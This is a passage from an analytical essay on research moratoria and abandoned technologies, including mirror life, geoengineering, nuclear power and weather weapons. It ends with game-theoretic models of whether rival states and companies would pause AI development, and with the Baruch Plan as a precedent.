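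The commitments that followed have varied in strength. At a 2025 conference named after Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 went further by barring federal money for creating mirror organisms, but it does not name the ingredients that Adamala and colleagues wanted to restrict. According to Huxiu, no government had banned the research by law as of September 2026.

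Whether a moratorium on mirror life works may depend on research into its ingredients. One group of biologists is learning to make longer mirror molecules, and another is trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Both have good reasons for their work, and neither is trying to make mirror life, but together they could make it much easier for someone else to do so. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it. A National Academies workshop has discussed which milestones toward mirror life might need governance.

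RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention must include China, because a mirror organism could be catastrophic whoever made it, and that secrecy would only arouse suspicion. Scientists raised the alarm at least a decade early and have so far used the time well. But their restraint has hardly faced a test, because nobody could make a mirror bacterium today.

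### Solar geoengineering

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity meant their 2010 decision on climate engineering to last until there was an adequate scientific basis and effective regulation. The decision is an invitation, so it binds nobody, and the United States is not a party to the convention. If the purpose was to give governments time to study and regulate the technology, they did little with that time. Switzerland proposed in 2019 and again in 2024 that the UN Environment Assembly have experts examine the subject, but withdrew the proposal both times because governments could not agree.

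Several experiments were stopped anyway, for other reasons. British researchers planned to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon, to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles. They cancelled the test in 2012 after protests and a dispute over a patent application. Harvard researchers wanted to release a small amount of mineral dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 they called off a preliminary flight in Sweden, which would have released nothing, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. They abandoned the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk.

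Determined opponents, rather than a law against solar geoengineering, stopped these teams. A few were enough because the teams depended on public institutions or local permission. This kind of halt is effective but wasteful, because nobody has defined what would end it and nobody is assigned to learn anything while it lasts.

In 2022, academics proposed a non-use agreement to make the restraint deliberate. Under it, governments would promise not to fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy the technology. African environment ministers supported the idea the following year. Critics, including many climate scientists, replied that governments may need to know whether the technology works, if only to resist someone who wants to use it recklessly.

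Private actors have been less cautious than universities. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, which led the Mexican government to announce a ban. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. Public funding has also begun to return. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. The informal halt was therefore weakening before governments had agreed on any rules.

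Herzog and Parson had noticed part of this pattern in 2016. Funders, under pressure from both sides, avoided large research programmes, so the experiments that went ahead relied on private or unrestricted money, gaps in regulation and sometimes concealment. Scientists learned little from these experiments, which provoked considerable opposition.

### What did the restraining?

| Case | Who had to stop | Planned length | What happened |
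|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Until a conference | Mostly resumed after seven months |
| Influenza, 2012 | 39 researchers, voluntarily | 60 days | Resumed after a year |
| Risky virus research, 2014 | Federally funded researchers | About a year | Resumed after three years, with reviews |
| Risky virus research, 2025 | Federally funded researchers | Until a new policy | Became a funding ban in 2026 |
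| Embryos and fetuses, 1974 | Federally funded researchers | Four months | Lifted, then returned; partly still in force |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Federally funded researchers; others voluntarily | Five years for several societies | No federal law and no known cloned child |
| Heritable editing, 2019 | Nobody, as governments did not adopt it | About five years | New call in 2025 for ten years |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists, voluntarily; US funding barred from 2026 | Until there is evidence of safety | No known attempts |
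| Climate engineering, 2010 | Nobody is bound | Until there is science and regulation | Some experiments cancelled, others privately funded |

Weak demand explains only some of these outcomes. It probably explains why nobody has cloned a person, and it makes mirror life easy to give up. But it cannot explain the pause in recombinant DNA research. Biologists badly wanted to do those experiments and rushed to do them once the rules allowed it. The moratorium held them back for seven months when they would otherwise have gone ahead. The influenza halt was similar, since its signatories believed in the research throughout and returned to it.

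Both research communities were small, however. In 1974 few laboratories had the skills for recombinant DNA work, and their leaders knew one another. Only a handful of groups made bird flu viruses more transmissible. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have found it hard to publish the results, which was the main reason for doing the work. Sandberg similarly observes that prohibitions restrain research more easily than they restrain finished technologies, because scientists mostly work openly, in organisations that obey the law, and want grants and prestige. A company that keeps its methods secret and earns its money from customers has much less to fear from colleagues' disapproval.

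Research is easier to pause while it depends on public money. In 2014 the American government stopped two dozen virus experiments this way without passing a law. Withholding public money did not stop embryo research. Demand again explains the difference, since patients, investors and several state governments were willing to pay for the work on embryos.

So the moratorium itself seems to have mattered most where a few eager researchers depended on one another's good opinion and expected to resume soon. No voluntary halt in these cases lasted for decades despite strong demand.

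### Does the research move elsewhere?

A common objection to moratoria is that the research continues abroad or with private funding. The best evidence comes from reproductive medicine. When the US government restricted funding for embryonic stem cell research, privately funded work went on, and Sandberg notes that some states offered grants to keep researchers from leaving. In 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy conceived with a donor's mitochondria. His team had transferred the embryo to the mother's womb in Mexico because American regulators would not have allowed the procedure.

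Not all the research moved, however. Herzog and Parson describe the damage to embryonic stem cell research as substantial, especially for early work that was too far from any product to attract investors. Some scientists relocated, and others gave up promising projects or took legal risks. The restrictions would have harmed the field much less if all the research had moved.

American money paid for studies of bat viruses at the Wuhan laboratory, but the grant began some months before the 2014 pause. It therefore does not prove that the pause drove dangerous virus research to China, as people sometimes claim. It does show that a funder can support work abroad that it might hesitate to support at home. The 2026 policy addresses this by barring federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern", but it does not affect what other governments fund.

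When a moratorium pushes work to another country, the harm depends on the kind of work. A fertility procedure in Mexico puts one family at risk, and a moratorium that sends a few patients there may still protect most of the others. A single laboratory working with a potential pandemic virus or a mirror bacterium could put the wider population at risk, so moving that work somewhere with weaker safety rules could leave everyone worse off than letting it stay. For most of these fields, nobody has counted how many projects stopped, moved or continued under another name, so both sides argue largely from anecdotes.

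## What unbuilt and abandoned technologies show

Many decisions to hold back a technology never become a moratorium. An air force cancels a project, a company's lawyers advise against one, or a ministry moves the money elsewhere, and the only trace may be a memo in an archive. Several writers have collected such cases to find out how often people give up technologies they had reason to want. Some concluded that this happens surprisingly often and others that it hardly ever does, partly because they counted different things.

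### Maas's list

Matthijs Maas has the longest list of candidate cases. In online comments about the project, he said it had about 160, many still needing much more analysis. He rated the cases on how strong the restraint was and how well the lessons carry over to advanced AI, and called these ratings subjective.

His essay for Verfassungsblog describes a sample. Some are long delays, for which he gives six kinds of cause:

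| Cause of delay | Maas's example | Did anyone deliberately hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the opportunity | The flying shuttle in weaving | No |
| Confusion about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed | Yes, but by mistake |
| Local taste | Electric cars in the United States in the early 1900s | No, buyers preferred petrol cars |
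| Government policy | Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Disputed |
| Infighting | India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles | Unclear |
| Earlier choices | Neural networks, which lost money and attention to other kinds of AI | No |

Few of these delays count as restraint, and some of the explanations are debatable. For example, Maas says American buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but electric cars also had a short range because of the batteries of the time.

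Maas's other examples, technologies that somebody proposed or started and then dropped, are more useful. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet. In some cases the people in charge thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and in others they were fighting over budgets. In a few, Maas thinks, they were worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

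Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would lead us to expect. To test this, someone would have to work out beforehand which projects a self-interested government would have pursued. Bombs much smaller than Teller's can already destroy any city, so a government could have rejected his out of self-interest alone.

### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works, adopted a stricter rule for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which "some actor might have expected to capture substantial value" from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This rule excludes projects that offered little value and those that mainly endangered their owners. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, completed three studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power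 and vaccine trials. The studies can show how restraint happens but not how often, because he looked for promising examples rather than a random sample.

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes countries that had access to nuclear power and made opposite choices about it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters voted against it. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in April 2023.

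The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The first reactor begun after 1978 that utilities went on to finish was started in 2013. Heninger could not tell whether opponents of nuclear power had planned this or the regulators had no reason to care about cost.

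He estimates what Americans gave up. If American builders could match South Korean construction costs, nuclear power might be $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour than coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that (800 million) from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. These figures depend heavily on what nuclear power replaces. Coal supplied only a fifth of the country's electricity in 2022, and replacing the same amount of natural gas power would save little money and about 2,000 lives a year.

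Nuclear power fits the project's rule only loosely. Germans who feared an accident were worried about their own safety, and the people who would have breathed cleaner air were mostly not the ones deciding whether to build. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from the three studies, acknowledges that the biggest reason to doubt those lessons is uncertainty about incentives. Society would have gained a great deal, but it is unclear how much any one company or official could have gained, and so how strong the temptation was.

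The same article explains how restraint can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction, as later happened with solar panels. Then utilities built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply, and the high costs gave them another reason not to build. But a rich new customer can change this. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists technology firms, which need electricity for data centres, among the main backers of an American nuclear revival.

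*Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) presents vaccine challenge trials as a case of delay rather than refusal. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for thousands of people to catch the disease naturally. Ethics boards have approved dozens of challenge trials, for malaria, cholera and other diseases. In 2020 about 38,000 people volunteered for one for COVID-19, but researchers did not run it until regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger blames the incentives of the boards, which attract criticism when a study they approved goes wrong and get almost no credit when one succeeds.

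Heninger calculates that challenge trials could have delivered vaccines two months sooner, saving the United States about $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives. A cruder method, which compares deaths before and after vaccination began, gives about 20,000 lives. Both estimates assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but Heninger also reports that preparation takes at least eight months. Even if they had started in January, they would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Challenge trials may therefore not have saved the two months unless researchers had prepared before the pandemic or skipped steps, and the incentive that ethics boards resisted may have been much smaller than the estimates suggest.

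### When bans succeed and fail

Sandberg compares bans that failed with bans that worked. American officials tried to limit the spread of encryption software in the 1990s but failed because code crosses borders so easily. Decades of drug prohibition have held back research on the drugs far more than their production. One ban that worked was the 1995 international agreement against laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross called it the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had outlawed a weapon of military interest before any army used it in battle.

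From such cases Sandberg draws three conditions that help a ban succeed:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- A single body decides and enforces.

Bans tend to fail under the opposite conditions, such as when many regulators, developers and customers are involved. He adds that no ban has been watertight.

These conditions are sensible, but Sandberg derived them from the same cases they explain, and he doesn't say whether a ban needs all three. Chemical weapons are an awkward case because many countries could make them and several have used them, yet he considers the ban fairly effective and notes that it has a capable enforcement organisation. Governments created that organisation by treaty, so a single point of enforcement is partly something people can build. American legislators did something similar with online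 gambling in 2006. They left gamblers alone but forbade banks and card companies to process the payments, which kept the American market small although many people wanted to bet.

Success is also hard to judge. Sandberg lists Canada's prohibition of margarine among the less successful attempts, but by his dates it lasted from 1886 to 1949, and the dairy farmers who had lobbied for it may well have been satisfied.

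Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, is much more pessimistic in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*. He searched the past thousand years for official prohibitions of a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about forty. He calls prohibitions "in effect postponements" and argues that they are rare, hard to enforce and getting shorter, and that a technology banned in one country will thrive elsewhere.

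Kelly's evidence that prohibitions are getting shorter is a chart of how long each one lasted against the year it began. He included only prohibitions that had ended, so he left out those still in force, such as the one on biological weapons. A ban that started ten years before he drew the chart could therefore appear on it only if it had lasted less than ten years, whereas one that started in 1500 could have lasted for centuries. The chart would slope downwards even if bans were not getting shorter. He could have included the ongoing prohibitions and counted each as lasting at least as long as it had so far, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

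It is also hard to say whether forty is a small number. Kelly counts only official injunctions, which leaves out cancelled projects and ethics boards' refusals, and he doesn't estimate how many technologies anyone seriously wanted to ban. His conclusion is less hostile to moratoria than his title suggests, because a moratorium is meant to postpone. He mentions that the Amish find such delays useful.

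### Missing cases and false ones

All of these surveys depend on written records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments and inventors seriously consider 100 technologies. They build 60, and historians know about all of them. They renounce the other 40, but only 10 of those decisions leave a public record. A historian would find 70 technologies, 10 of them renounced, and conclude that restraint happens in 14% of cases, when the true figure is 40%.

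Maas thinks errors of this kind are common. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms-control treaties but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. Some of the missing records are secret. Since 1952, for example, American officials have had a formal power to order inventors to keep a patent application secret for national security reasons.

The opposite error is to count failures as restraint. Suppose now that historians find all 100 technologies, but that people renounced only 10 of the 40 they did not build. The other 30 were too expensive or did not work. Someone who counts all 40 as restraint gets 40%. Leaving out the failures, people renounced 10 of the 70 technologies that they could have had, which is 14%. Both errors can also occur together:

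| Illustration | Built | Renounced | Failed | Unbuilt cases on record | Restraint according to the record | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records are missing | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 14% | 40% |
| Failures count as restraint | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40% | 14% |
| Both errors | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 14% | 14% |

A historian who finds 60 built technologies and 10 unbuilt ones can't tell whether 14% or 40% of all the technologies went unbuilt, because records of other unbuilt ones may be missing. To settle how common restraint is, researchers therefore need to establish why each project ended as well as find more cases.

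Existing surveys disagree about whether even well-known projects were abandoned out of restraint. Project Excalibur was an American plan to destroy missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Maas lists it among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risk and treaty commitments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists it separately from technologies that people declined to pursue out of concern for others, though without having investigated it. If the laser could never have worked, abandoning it was not an example of restraint.

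### Weather weapons

During the Vietnam War the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply routes. The flights ended in 1972. In 1976 the UN General Assembly approved ENMOD, a treaty against the hostile use of environmental modification, and it came into force in October 1978, according to Carnegie Council's *Environmental War*. As far as anyone knows, no country has a useful weather weapon today.

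Cremer and Kemp write that the treaty "seems to have successfully curtailed further research". Some evidence suggests that American officials took the weapon seriously. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* includes a recommendation that President Nixon order a review of the weapon's military usefulness. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* reported in 1974 that every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, thought some restraint was in the country's interest. The Chiefs preferred none. They may have objected on principle to any limit on their freedom, but they would have had more reason to object if they thought the weapon might prove useful.

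Sandberg points out that weather modification was limited and unreliable. If so, governments gave up very little. The American position supports him. The Joint Chiefs were willing to accept a limited version of the restrictions, and *National Security Decision Memorandum 277*, signed by Kissinger, conveys President Ford's decision to adopt it. That version covered only techniques with "long-term, widespread, or severe effects", and nobody could reliably produce effects on that scale by changing the weather.

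ENMOD also forbids hostile use rather than research, and civilian work on weather modification has continued. Chatham House's *Geoengineering* (2022) reports that China planned to be able to modify the weather over half its territory by 2025, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were expanding their rain-making. This work apparently hasn't brought a weather weapon within easy reach, which suggests that the main obstacle is the physics of the atmosphere rather than the treaty.

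The two explanations are compatible, and an American military study from 1994 offered both. According to the extract in The Black Vault's *Artificial Clouds / Weather Modification*, the study attributed slow progress since the 1940s to scientific complexity, legal battles, social concerns and the difficulty of control by several levels of government. It also proposed a partly space-based weather-control system, so the treaty had not stopped officers from thinking about the subject.

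Historians could use archives to learn which explanation matters more. Yearly military spending on weather research is the best place to start. If it collapsed before negotiations began, the treaty cannot have been the cause. If it held steady until governments signed the treaty and then fell, although the technical results had not worsened, Cremer and Kemp are probably right. Internal evaluations would show whether officers believed seeding had worked in Vietnam. In 1974 the Department of Defense reviewed its weather-modification programmes, their capabilities and the research it planned, and historians could compare those plans with what it later funded. The strongest evidence that the treaty had an effect would be a promising proposal that government lawyers rejected because of it.

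Soviet records would be even more revealing. Soviet leaders broke the Biological Weapons Convention to pursue a weapon they valued, so if they gave up on weather weapons, they probably thought them useless.

On the evidence so far, Sandberg has the better case. The treaty may have made another attempt more embarrassing, but no army could have relied on the weapon it covered.

### Nuclear weapons programmes and Japanese guns

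Nuclear weapons are a better test because they are known to work. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and says that governments abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, so more than twenty programmes seem to have ended without a lasting arsenal. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of military-economic adaptationism, in which every government that can acquire a powerful weapon does so.

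Not all of the more than twenty governments in Maas's count gave up the bomb freely, and some had only considered a programme. Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after its defeat in 1991. South Africa came closer to a free choice when it dismantled the six bombs it had built, but by then the Cold War was ending and it had less reason to fear an attack. Some governments also had an American promise to defend them, which gave them part of the protection a bomb would have provided. Sandberg thinks that controls on materials and components helped, because building a bomb takes serious engineering, but that non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law.

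These cases show that many states can refrain from acquiring a weapon that a few others keep. Their restraint makes nuclear war less likely, but the world as a whole has not relinquished nuclear weapons.

The supposed Japanese ban on guns is much weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. Maas says it lasted 250 years, while Kelly says a century. Most accounts in English draw on a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, who wrote that the Japanese gave up guns for more than two hundred years. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians flatly reject this. A 1588 order to disarm villagers did mention firearms, but officials mainly used it to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class.

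Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boars, deer and other animals. In part of the Kumamoto domain, they owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns by 1836.

Perry's steamships still illustrate Dafoe's point about the consequences of falling behind. But Japan spent most of the period at peace and faced no serious foreign enemy, so its rulers had little reason to pay for better guns. Japan's case shows weak competition rather than a society refusing a weapon it needed.

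Sandberg also doubts two other often-cited examples. The Ottoman Empire's ban on printing, which supposedly lasted three centuries, may be largely a European story invented to explain why the empire seemed backward. China's bans on overseas trade changed in purpose and strictness between dynasties, and officials aimed them at pirates and rebels rather than at ships as a technology. Kelly's three longest prohibitions include the Japanese ban on guns and the Chinese ban on ships. Correcting these stories weakens the case that societies could once hold back technology for centuries, and Kelly's claim that they have since lost the ability.

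### Has anyone given up a technology as valuable as AI?

None of these cases involved a technology that was both as profitable as AI and pursued by so many companies and governments at once. Nuclear weapons offered comparable military power, but no company could sell them to the public. Nuclear power was worth billions of dollars a year, but countries that rejected it could still get electricity from coal, gas and, later, solar power. Vaccine makers could have earned more from faster trials, but they expected to sell their vaccines anyway.

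Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, looked for precedents for restraining AI that could do most human work. They think such AI might increase economic output tenfold or more, and they found almost no precedents because hardly any technology has had that effect. The technologies that came closest are the inventions behind farming and the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export certain machines. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws.

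The English example is less discouraging than it first appears. England was trying to keep a profitable technology for itself, not to restrain it, and its own factories adopted the machines as fast as they could. Every other country had good reason to defeat the policy. A pause that all the leading countries wanted would face less resistance, although smuggling could still be profitable. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but like Barnett, they think limits would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

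They expect attempts to control AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, with governments reaching some agreements but not enough to stop the technology from spreading. That seems reasonable if AI offers a decisive military advantage. If most of its value is commercial, the bans on profitable goods that Sandberg lists may be a better guide, and those bans have had mixed results.

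Maas, who is more hopeful about restraint in general, also thinks AI is a hard case. Governments and companies have dropped technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI companies sell each version of their systems while they build the next, and no single institution is in charge. By Sandberg's conditions, AI's large data centres count in favour of a ban, but the demand for AI and the number of developers count against one.

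Partial success may also be worth less with AI. According to the summary of the AI Impacts studies, the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built. Someone worried about nuclear waste will consider two plants about twice as bad as one, so Italy reduced the problem by closing its four plants even though France kept its own. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, restraint that worked as well as it has with nuclear power would not be enough.

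## Whether rival states and companies would agree to stop

If a single AI system could endanger everyone, nearly all the leading developers would have to stop at once. People who think they never will usually argue that each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, two rivals each decide whether to stop or continue. The first number in each cell is the benefit to A, and the second is the benefit to B.

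| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 5 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. So A should continue either way, and so should B. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had stopped. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each gains by breaking the promise.

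Now suppose that going ahead alone is worth 2 rather than 5, perhaps because the technology endangers whoever builds it.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is now a trust game, in which A does best to stop if B stops and to continue if B continues. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither side can gain by changing course alone. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop.

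An agreement can turn the first game into the second by punishing cheats. Cheating gains 2 in the first table, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 4. If they catch nobody, no penalty is large enough, which is why verification matters so much. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can also punish a cheat by ending their cooperation, but that threat won't deter cheating if the first to build superintelligence gains a permanent advantage.

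According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That is true in both tables, so to know which game the companies are playing, we would need to know what each would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

### A model of two superpowers

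Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when pausing would be in a government's own interest. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses may still win, and its system would then be safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a disaster for both sides. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

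Four variables decide what each state should do:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead, which sets the odds of winning when both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, compares the disaster with the value of a safe win, so a cost of 5 means the disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
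- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reduces the effect of a lead or a burst of speed on who wins.

If *r* is the risk from racing and *L* is a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, the state will keep to a mutual pause as long as

*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − exp(−*r* / *σ*)) × *L* − 1.

For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, *W* is 1 and *L* is 0.5. With *r* at 0.15 and *σ* at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. The table shows what each rival can expect at three costs.

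| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

At a cost of 1, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 5 they are in a trust game, and at 10 each should pause even if the other races. Katja Grace's simpler game had a similar pattern. According to the equations, a state facing a cost of 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will, but at a cost of 5, 20% is enough.

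When one state has a clear lead, the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the frontrunner would win 73% of the time, it will keep to a mutual pause at any cost above 0.4, but the laggard will do so only if the cost is above 2.8. If the frontrunner would win 95% of the time, it should pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard should race unless the cost is above 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this last situation "Subversion" because the laggard takes advantage of the frontrunner's caution.

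A pause is easier to keep when the winner of the race gains a smaller advantage. For equal rivals, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations someone always builds it, so "luck" would be a better name.

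The model favours pausing in two ways. First, it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and that it is perfectly safe. Real negotiators would be considering a pause that might last decades and leave the danger unsolved. Second, it ties the speed a state gains by racing to the risk it takes, so a government that puts the risk at 1% gains hardly any speed by racing and would keep to a mutual pause at any cost above 3.8. But a country that stops for two years loses two years of progress however safe the technology is. If racing carried a 1% risk and gave the same speed as before, the threshold would be about 38.

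Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The states in their model choose once, know the true cost of a disaster and act as single decision-makers, whereas real politicians also want to win elections. They expect that adding countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

They also argue that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, which would bring a stable pause closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked one of their examples, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. The evidence shows concern about AI but not willingness to stop. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for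 a pause since 2023.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar decision after the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about AI, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when politicians took seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for every country to hand the technology over to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work.

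The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They had some reason to think so, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened itself to inspection. Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs outlawed and destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

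Roussel's model predicts that the weaker side will refuse, but we can't tell from the refusal which game the two countries were playing. If Stalin wanted a bomb even if the Americans destroyed theirs, no better plan would have worked, but if he would have stopped in return for fairer terms, the negotiators missed a chance. His programme was already under way, and spies were supplying it with American secrets, so he gave up less by refusing than a country starting from nothing would have. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing firm conclusions from one case.

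The superpowers later agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. They doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a comparable agreement before they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

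### What else carries over from nuclear weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Critics say the two technologies are too different for nuclear history to be a guide. AI is mostly software, has thousands of civilian uses and comes largely from private companies, and no event has yet united governments about its dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts, warnings and a sense of what politicians have been willing to consider.

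Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rival powers could deter one another from trying to build superintelligence on their own by threatening to sabotage the project, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. A credible threat would lower the benefit of racing, as a penalty does in the first table. But a government would have to notice a rival's project in time to sabotage it, and the sabotage could start a war.

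Another study, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. They find that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Better safety measures could therefore speed up the race, which is a problem for anyone who would rather make AI safer than slow it down.

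The warnings are mostly about secrecy and fairness. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that a leading AI developer can't count on staying far enough ahead to leave safety work until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy damages the trust that an agreement would need. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it preserves one country's lead.

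Jeffrey Ding studied American help with nuclear safety for the Soviet Union, Russia and China, a less ambitious goal than stopping. He found that countries could share simple safety technology fairly easily, but complex technology required close cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. If the same is true of AI, rivals who don't trust each other enough to stop may also find it hard to help each other develop it more safely.

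Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful, but this partly reflects her method. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations, so her review was unlikely to include people who considered the comparison worthless. Even so, the cautionary lessons are probably sounder than the proposals to copy an institution. Many of the works she reviewed discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and most of those stress how poorly the model fits.

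### Appeals and promises since 2023

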